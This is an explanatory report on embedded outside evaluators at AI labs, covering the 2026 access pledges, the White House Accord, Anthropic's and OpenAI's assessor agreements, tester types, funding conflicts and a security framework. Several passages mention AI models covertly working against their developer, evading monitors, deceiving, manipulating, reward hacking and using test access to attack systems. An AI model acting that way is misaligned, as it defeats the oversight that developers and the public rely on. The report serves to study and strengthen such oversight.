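Sam Altman replied that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He was answering Amodei's proposal, so "the same" most naturally means all of it, including checking OpenAI's commitments. But his post did not list the evaluators' jobs, and on the narrowest reading he promised only independence and employee-like access. A few days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

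Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which doesn't commit xAI to anything. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would make outside access to internal models even more important.

### The auditor clause in the White House Accord

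On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main provisions. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. A committee of independent board members receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

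Since the controls apply during training, the audit should cover models the public can't use. The clause doesn't specify what the auditor may see, how long the audit should last, or whether any of it will be public. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord also creates no common auditor or single testing method. A company could probably satisfy the clause with a short, private review by a firm it chooses.

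Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It calls for much less than Amodei and Altman had offered two weeks earlier. The difference matters because OpenAI later cited the Accord when it announced its assessors.

### Bargaining over publication

Evaluators and companies then had to turn the pledges into contracts. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

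Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer.

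By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### What Anthropic has done

The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

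Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This concern applies to METR, which agreed a month later to assess OpenAI too. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment truly needs them. The team's work is also closed to the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who studies alignment risks.

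Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three levels:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
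- At the middle level they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.
- METR's level adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

SecureBio has the lowest level of access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

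The first embedded partner Anthropic named, in September, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, but when Anthropic announced the partnership, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

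For METR, the announced terms come close to the pledge. They give a team broad access and let it report on company practices and publish without a veto. The main departure is the exclusion of model architecture, and how much that matters depends on how often Anthropic grants exceptions. Too little has been published to tell how the terms work in practice. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted, which is discouraging, but it is only a partial test of the new redaction rules because the project began in August, before this arrangement.

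### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, have tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use. It offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to fit each assessment. These resources can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the people who did the work.

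The table draws on OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' own statements, partly as thezvi and Mother Jones quote them.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; possibly a second, broader review of monitoring | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using models' internals |
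| Team | Six people | Size not reported | Size not reported | Size not reported |
| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported |
| Models and data | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; training data; records of interventions and flagged behaviour | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Selected released and unreleased models; evaluations and results; safety-case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
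| Contact with staff | People OpenAI has approved | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not reported |
| Publication and redaction | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Not reported | Findings for the public, but no results about internal-only models | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

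Apollo's assessment is the most substantial. If all six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 520 person-days, eight times the combined total for the three embedded exercises earlier in 2026. The first stage covers selected models and their training. One of the two reports will cover training incentives, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use, and whether a monitor could detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

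METR will study one training run, the largest, which is a good choice because new behaviour seems most likely to appear there. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI says it wants METR to find failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed. The agreement for the second METR assessment was still preliminary in November because the two sides had not settled the assessment's scope.

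Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This is worth checking because if the tests miss these behaviors, OpenAI's reassuring results mean less than they seem to. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If it found that a test missed deception in an unreleased model, OpenAI would know, but the public would have to wait until Transluce could show the same failure in a released one.

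Goodfire's role differs from the others'. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but that is different from giving the public an independent account of them.

### Do the terms match the pledge?

OpenAI has agreed to much of the access to training that Amodei described. Apollo, METR and Goodfire will all examine training or what it produces, which few outsiders had done before.

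Amodei proposed ongoing access, but Transluce's first visit lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. The assessors also have less access than employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team.

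The most important difference is the assessors' task. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list. The evaluation that OpenAI's staff let continue after the June alert shows why this matters. An assessor studying the model's behaviour could learn a great deal from that evaluation without asking why nobody stopped it. The answer would probably be in messages between staff, so the lack of Slack access is a serious limitation. There is a case for some limits, since Slack contains personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety, and staff may write less freely if outsiders can read everything. Giving assessors access only to the channels where staff handle alerts and incidents would address most of these concerns.

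Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, if an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call an attestation.

If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor during a long run, Apollo could look for the change in the logs and publish it if they confirmed the account. If there were no logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but readers presumably would not learn about the monitor. The rule prevents one employee's mistake from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that left no written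 record.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. As in the design by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. Apollo can tell readers how much this weakens the report.

OpenAI does better when judged against the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. thezvi finds that plausible but worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge by citing the Accord and not mentioning the pledge.

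### OpenAI's reply, and why assessors accept

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

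The offer to consider more interviews is useful, although the company learns whom the assessors want to question when they ask to speak to a particular person. The argument about standards is less convincing, because Altman himself had chosen the standard "employee-like", which is clear enough to rule out a short list of approved colleagues. By November there was also a working example at Anthropic. OpenAI could fairly argue that it needs time to reach that level, especially with four organisations at once, but its present terms are still not employee-like.

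The assessors have reasons to accept anyway. They can examine unreleased models, checkpoints and training records that outsiders could not otherwise see. OpenAI says it developed the protocols with their input, so taking part also lets them influence the terms that later assessors may get. Transluce says it will provide independent insights to both the company and the public. Its intended second visit would be longer, cover more models, and include information on how test results affect release decisions. Nathan Calvin called METR's part of the programme extremely narrow, but he considers these collaborations reasonable if they are a first step.

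Whether the assessors were wise to accept the pilots' restrictions therefore depends largely on whether the second round brings wider access. Transluce's intended second visit and METR's second assessment are not yet firmly agreed. Meanwhile, by taking part now, the assessors let OpenAI point to independent assessments before it has delivered the access Altman promised.

### Three dismissed researchers

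Two days after the Accord was signed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article, presents both sides, but Koch and the two co-authors help AI whistleblowers and clearly side with the researchers.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with OpenAI's senior executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people.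 Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of a mistake by OpenAI's IT department, and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI had given no further evidence by 12 October, so outsiders do not know what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which procedures they broke. The three cases may also differ, since Wang's account concerns an email and not a conversation with an evaluator. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That may be what happened, but OpenAI could also have shared information through approved channels and dismissed the researchers for going around them, and too few details are available to tell.

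In statements that thezvi reproduces, all three researchers describe the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalls that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three are former employees in a dispute with OpenAI, so they are hardly neutral, but they had seen this work from the inside, and their description of the terms matches what OpenAI and Apollo published.

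The dismissals may make assessments harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee considering approaching an assessor now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about handling information. People on the approved list have some protection because the company has authorised them to talk, but everyone else has a reason to keep quiet, including anyone who knows about a problem that OpenAI did not think to include in the scope.

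### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google, Meta and xAI promised to have an outside auditor when they signed the Accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a significant positive step that every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. But the Accord does not require employee-like access, and none of the three appears to have publicly committed to providing it. Reuters and NPR reports on embedded evaluation from October and November describe such programmes only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

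The other companies may have hired auditors without announcing it, since the Accord does not require them to tell the public. Google and Meta had also let METR examine their best internal models in February and March, so they have some experience of giving outsiders access.

Microsoft has promised less. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has also made no known commitment to embedded evaluators.

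## Who should be allowed to test?

All the embedded assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic named in the autumn of 2026 are private organisations, and the companies chose them. Government institutes, universities and rival developers could test internal models too. Choosing testers is difficult because the people who understand these models best tend to work for the developers, used to work for them, or need their goodwill to keep working.

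### Seven kinds of tester

The judgements in the table are rough, and most have exceptions.

| Tester | Example | Competence | Independence | Security | Public accountability | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | OpenAI's replay of 54,218 staff tasks with Astra | Highest | None | No new outsiders, but insiders can steal | Only what the company publishes | Largest |
| Home government's institute | CAISI's tests of GPT-5 | High for hacking and weapons | From companies, but not from politics | Can hold classified material | To elected officials; few details public | Limited by budget and hiring |
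| Non-profit evaluator | METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report | High for agents and alignment | Partial, because it needs access | Varies | Publishes, with redactions | Small teams |
| Commercial auditor | Faculty's planned work at Anthropic | Good on procedures, uneven on models | Weak if the client pays and chooses | Used to confidential work | Often reports only to the client | Can grow with demand |
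| Academics | OpenAI's early-access programme | Good at new methods | Often strong | Usually weakest | Publish openly | Many people, little computing power |
| Rival developer | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other in 2025 | Very high | Has a competing interest | Highest risk to trade secrets | Voluntary | Large, but busy |
| Foreign government's institute | UK AISI's test of Astra | High in a few countries | From the company, but has national interests | Depends on the alliance | To its own public | Limited |

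A developer's own staff are well placed to test its models, but they aren't independent. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results and make them hard to compare. Testing in-house doesn't guarantee secrecy either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing details of the data centres where Google trains its models.

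Government institutes can run some tests that private bodies can't. Testing whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon requires someone who can recognise a correct answer, and the correct answers are secret. Institutes also have experience. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. At 20 business days each, testing them one at a time would have taken 600 business days, and two years contain only about 500. So the institute must have run tests in parallel or kept many of them short.

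Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on politicians. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. In April 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department dropped its plan to make Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, CAISI's director when he was already joining.

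UK AISI is a foreign government body to an American developer, yet that month it had access to Mythos Preview while CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly did not. So expertise and trust sometimes count for more than nationality. Most other countries have no such arrangement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes whose ten members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union, develops shared methods of measurement, but good methods don't give a member access to a model. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

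Non-profit evaluators can do work closer to reviewing an argument than to running a test. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result. The changes probably improved the report, but a reviewer that helps improve a report is then partly reviewing its own work.

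Academics have had much less access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to examine its next models, build new tests and demonstrate dangerous abilities. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal testing. Such a programme is good at finding problems nobody had thought to test for, but it is less suited to deciding whether a model is ready, because the researchers choose their own topics and may leave out important ones.

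### When rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests.

In a test of how often models make up facts, OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which helped more readily with misuse.

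Both companies published findings favorable to the other, so rivalry did not obviously distort the results. But companies that expect to test each other again have a reason to be polite, which could also explain the favorable findings. Each team had also developed its tests on its own company's models, so differences in scores may partly reflect how well each test suited an unfamiliar model.

More importantly, all six models were already public. A competitor that tested an internal model would learn how good the developer's next product will be, and the access might help it copy the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have built its models by querying OpenAI's on a large scale, a technique known as distillation. Developers could reduce this risk by exchanging tests instead of models, with each running the other's tests on its own unreleased model. They would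 then need an outsider to confirm that nobody had trained a model on the tests or left out bad results.

### Four views of who should have access

Anthropic's three levels of access put into practice the view that a few vetted specialists should see a great deal and others much less. The best argument for this is that deep access is wasted on anyone who can't use it. Evaluators who return to the same company also learn its infrastructure, and without that knowledge METR would probably have missed at least one of the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring. Each extra organisation is another possible source of leaks. But a few specialists may share blind spots, particularly if the developer picked them all.

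Others would put governments first. A government can hold classified information, compel a company to cooperate, and act on a bad result without losing revenue. Shakeel Hashim's criticism of the GPT-5.5 release points this way, because he argues that no developer should decide alone whether a model is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. But under either argument, a government could order the tests and receive the full results while leaving most of the testing to others.

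Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted laws for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI companies' work. Its paper *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system can produce different outputs from the same input, and that one that passed last month may behave differently after an update. Systems therefore have to be evaluated continually. Licensed private auditors could hire more staff as demand grew, which government institutes find difficult. A public authority could withdraw a careless auditor's licence.

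The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for audits, supports a similar division of work. Its founders and researchers from many other institutions published principles that include independence, access to information and continuous monitoring, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI has endorsed an Illinois bill to verify whether companies follow their own safety policies.

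The main worry about licensed auditors is that companies will shop for lenient ones. A licence helps only if the authority that grants it inspects the auditors' work, and for that the authority needs some of the technical staff that the scheme was supposed to save it from hiring. Licensing also doesn't create expertise, so if only a few dozen organisations in the world can evaluate advanced models, the first licensed auditors will mostly be people who already do this work.

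The essay *Model access for third-parties*, written in the summer of 2026, supports the widest access. It argues that outsiders who work on AI safety should have models as good as those the developers' own staff use. Its list of possible beneficiaries includes evaluators, academics, forecasters, grant-makers and people who build defences against hacking and disease, though it acknowledges that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit.

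The argument is mainly about using models for safety research. AI may soon do much of that research, so outsiders with an older model would fall behind. In the forecasts the essay uses, the best internal model multiplies the speed of software research by 84 in February 2029, while a model three months older multiplies it by only 9. The author expects these figures to overstate the difference for outsiders, because they would do other kinds of work. The forecasts are speculative, but the argument depends only on progress continuing to speed up, not on the exact numbers.

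Wide access would also help testing, because a researcher who uses a model every day notices things that a three-day test misses. However, one reader of the essay replied that people who study models need different access from people who use them, including the ability to fine-tune a model and examine its internals. Wide access through an ordinary interface would therefore serve people who use models much better than people who study them.

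There is also a political argument for wider access. Researchers quoted by Hurel and colleagues warn that very strict access rules could "centralise power and stifle critical research". If only the developer, a few approved evaluators and the government know what the best models can do, everyone else has to take their word for it. The essay does not call for public access, but it expresses a little concern about the government having much better access than the public.

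### Who pays, and who gets invited back?

METR addresses the problem of payment by refusing compensation for assessing risks. It relies on donations, including from UK AISI, but accepts no funding from the leading AI companies or gifts from their employees. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

This removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves several others. Companies give METR extensive free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations and research. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said that free use and its work with non-public models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR's policy is to weigh the skills a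 project needs against the risk of bias.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, because it thinks evaluation should grow into an established industry whose members earn a fair living (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in one of these organisations take no part in evaluating it.

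Apollo's rules stop a client from buying a particular result, but an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome one may still lose the next job. METR has the same problem without the fee. Let *p* be the chance of another invitation after a mild report, *q* the chance after a harsh one, *F* the fee for the next job, and *A* the value of the access and free computing that come with it. By writing the harsh report, the evaluator can expect to lose

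(*p* − *q*) × (*F* + *A*)

Suppose a harsh report cuts the evaluator's chance of another invitation from 90% to 60%, the fee is $200,000, and the access is worth $300,000. The expected loss is 30% of $500,000, or $150,000. An evaluator who takes no fee still has an expected loss of $90,000. These numbers are invented, but for a research organisation that can't do its work without the newest models, the value of access (*A*) may well be larger than the fee (*F*).

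Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pool money in an "AI Assessment Fund", which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would then no longer rely on the company they were judging for their pay. But the forum belongs to the developers, and even a fully independent fund would leave *p* and *q* unchanged if each company still chose its own evaluator. To remove the pressure altogether, someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluator and guarantee access.

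Rotating evaluators would also help, because an evaluator that knows it won't return has nothing to gain from a mild report. But rotation would lose much of the knowledge that makes a specialist useful, so a sensible arrangement might keep one experienced team and regularly add a new one.

Staff moves between evaluators and companies are harder to prevent. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluations for the government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. If evaluators couldn't hire former company staff, they would lose much of their knowledge. Requiring evaluators' staff to wait before joining a company they have assessed seems more practical, because it addresses the worry that they will go easy on a future employer.

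Evaluators' silence about access also protects companies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says it is a slip to confirm that METR does *not* have access to something, because this reveals information by exclusion. Staff also may not use non-public knowledge to comment on developers. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but their drawback became clear in the comments on *Model access for third-parties*. Readers asked whether METR could use Anthropic's Fable without its filters on AI research, and a METR employee said that METR had made no public statement about its actual access.

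Some readers defended this silence because a company that gives one group special access may face requests from many others. Another reader thought it clearly bad for evaluators to bar themselves from raising the issue. That reader has the better argument when the model is already on sale. Disclosing that an evaluator must use the public filters reveals no trade secret, and readers need to know it to interpret the results. According to another comment, Apollo did not have access to Fable without those filters, so at least one evaluator was able to disclose this.

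### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted its AEF-1 standard, a set of "minimum operating conditions". According to NPR, the standard includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest.

Knowing what access evaluators had, and for how long, helps readers tell apart results that look alike. Two evaluators could both report that they found no serious problem, one after a month with a helpful-only model and the other after four days with the filters on.

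SecureBio had far less time with Astra than AEF-1 recommends, and it disclosed the shortfall because of the standard. But the standard did not get SecureBio more time or stop it from publishing a result. In practice, the "minimum" was a benchmark for disclosure, and missing it had no automatic consequence.

Evaluators could push for stricter conditions by refusing to test for companies that don't meet them. An evaluator that refused alone might lose the work to someone less careful, which is the "race to the bottom" that Apollo Research has promised to try to prevent. If most evaluators refused together, a developer would have few alternatives, because the field is so small. But a joint refusal could leave the model without outside testing if the developer released it anyway. Evaluators need public pressure or a law requiring an outside test to make the threat of refusal credible.

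### What can go wrong with access

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its model LLaMA. Someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer can prevent this kind of leak by keeping the weights on its own computers.

Testers who never see the weights can still leak plans and results. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and even staff who know who developed the model avoid naming the developer. Only researchers who work on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

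Hazardous findings are a different problem, because a tester who publishes a universal jailbreak or a workable step towards a biological weapon helps attackers. Apollo Research therefore starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to lower it. This is prudent, but a company could use the same argument to hide an embarrassing weakness that it has already fixed. One compromise is to disclose immediately that a flaw exists and how severe it is, but explain how to exploit it only after it is fixed, as security researchers often do with ordinary software.

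A badly run test can do harm even if nothing leaks, as Anthropic learned from exercises with an unintended internet connection that an outside firm had supplied. Testers therefore need to be good at the dull work of checking cables, permissions and stop procedures, which a brilliant researcher may be bad at.

### The RUSI framework

Hurel and colleagues tried to match security measures to the access each tester needs. They consulted 39 experts, mainly in three online workshops in late 2025, and the think tank RUSI published the result in May 2026. Google supported the project.

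To apply the framework, a developer and a tester first list the access the test requires, such as querying the model, reading its internals, altering them, or seeing its training data. They note how deep it goes, from black-box queries to full white-box access. They then look up seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one;
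- manipulation of the model, for example by inserting a hidden trigger;
- ways around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- stolen passwords or keys;
- access that stays open after the job is over.

These could lead to weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm. Finally, the two sides choose technical, procedural and contractual controls for the most important risks.

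To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR mainly needs to query the model and read its chain of thought. Goodfire's work at OpenAI requires access to the models' internals. It is not public whether Goodfire only reads them or also alters them, so the table shows both. The ratings for each kind of access come from Hurel and colleagues.

| Risk | METR: querying | Goodfire: reading internals | Goodfire: altering internals |
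|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Way around safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access left open | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that an attack would be much harder without it. The rating doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. Goodfire's "high" for theft is more alarming than METR's "high" for getting around safeguards, because the developer can repair a safeguard but can't recover stolen weights. A tester who both reads and alters a model poses the risks in both columns.

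The most useful controls for METR cover keys and transcripts. The framework recommends credentials that expire automatically, a time limit on attacking the safeguards, and rules for storing and deleting the model's answers. METR already requires hardware-backed sign-in, restricts most services to approved devices, and has its security tested at least once a year. Attackers still stole one of its keys to public models in 2026. Separate permissions for each unreleased model limit what a thief could do with one key.

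Goodfire should work where the weights are already stored. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure computing environments from which nobody can export data, logs of each session, staff screening, and contracts that protect the developer's secrets. Goodfire should make any changes to a model on an isolated copy that OpenAI never uses for anything else. Otherwise a mistake, or an intruder with Goodfire's permissions, could affect the models that staff and customers rely on.

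The paper describes its ratings as indicative, and much of its evidence comes from expert opinion or from incidents unrelated to outside testing. It also makes the developer responsible for every technical control. That makes sense for most of the controls, but it gives the developer another reason to say that access must wait until they are ready. Two exclusions are more serious. The framework doesn't cover government testers, although their copies of a model would attract spies too. It also concentrates on harm caused by people and sets aside models that misbehave on their own.

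That second exclusion looked reasonable in late 2025, but it leaves out the most visible way testing has since gone wrong, the break-ins of 2026. An updated version should add an eighth risk, that the model itself will use its access to attack something. It should also add a matching control requiring the tester and the developer, before each run, to both check the network and agree who can stop the test.

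### Matching testers to questions

No single kind of tester is best for every question, so the choice should begin with what someone wants to know.

| Question | Best-placed tester | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have classified weapons knowledge? | Government institute | Can recognise correct answers and store them lawfully |
| Could it help a novice with dangerous biology? | Specialist such as SecureBio, with a government institute | Needs laboratory knowledge and careful handling of results |
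| Is the model aligned? | Embedded specialists, with the developer's staff | Needs internals, training records and a great deal of data |
| Does the company follow its own policy? | Auditor whom the company did not choose | Needs documents, logs and interviews more than research skill |
| Did a fix work? | Tester who found the flaw, then a new one | Can repeat the original attack and try fresh ones |
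| What has nobody thought to test? | Academics and many other users | Different people try different things |

Alignment is the hardest kind of testing to assign. The developer's staff have the most data but also the most to lose from an unfavorable result, and brief outside tests reveal little. A small outside team embedded at the developer is the best available compromise. Its findings would be more convincing if a second team with different methods and funders could examine some of the same evidence.

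Checking a company's compliance is quite different. To find out why nobody stopped OpenAI's evaluation after the June alert, an auditor would have needed experience of investigating organisations more than knowledge of how models work. Ordinary auditors have an advantage here, provided they don't also sell the company's products or advise it on its business. This condition would make the role awkward for Faculty, whose parent company does other business with Anthropic.

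### Where the positions still conflict

Assigning different questions to different testers settles part of the dispute. A government can test a model for nuclear secrets while a non-profit examines its alignment, and a company can give many testers access through a monitored interface but let far fewer access the weights. But some choices can't be divided up this way.

One disagreement is whether outsiders in general should be allowed to use a model during the months when only its developer has it. Supporters of wide access think they should, while those who favour admitting a few specialists see the small number of users as a safeguard. Vetting and logging can lower the risk from each additional user but not remove it. How many users are acceptable depends on whether misuse and theft seem worse than a few institutions having far better AI than everyone else.

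Another question is who picks the tester. Companies want testers they trust with their secrets, and so far Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own. Evaluators chosen by a government would no longer need to please the developer, but they might need to please a minister. An independent fund or licensing body would depend less on companies and governments, though someone would still have to appoint its board.

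Giving one government priority can also leave other countries less protected. Transformer reported in April 2026 that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States feared a disadvantage because Anthropic had limited Mythos to American organisations and UK AISI. Banks and power stations in those countries might face attacks from models of this kind whether or not they had been able to test one. Sharing test results with them would be safer than sharing the model, but a bank that receives a warning without the method behind it may not know what to repair. The government that controls the model may also prefer to keep some of the model's weaknesses and uses secret.

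## What does the law require before release?

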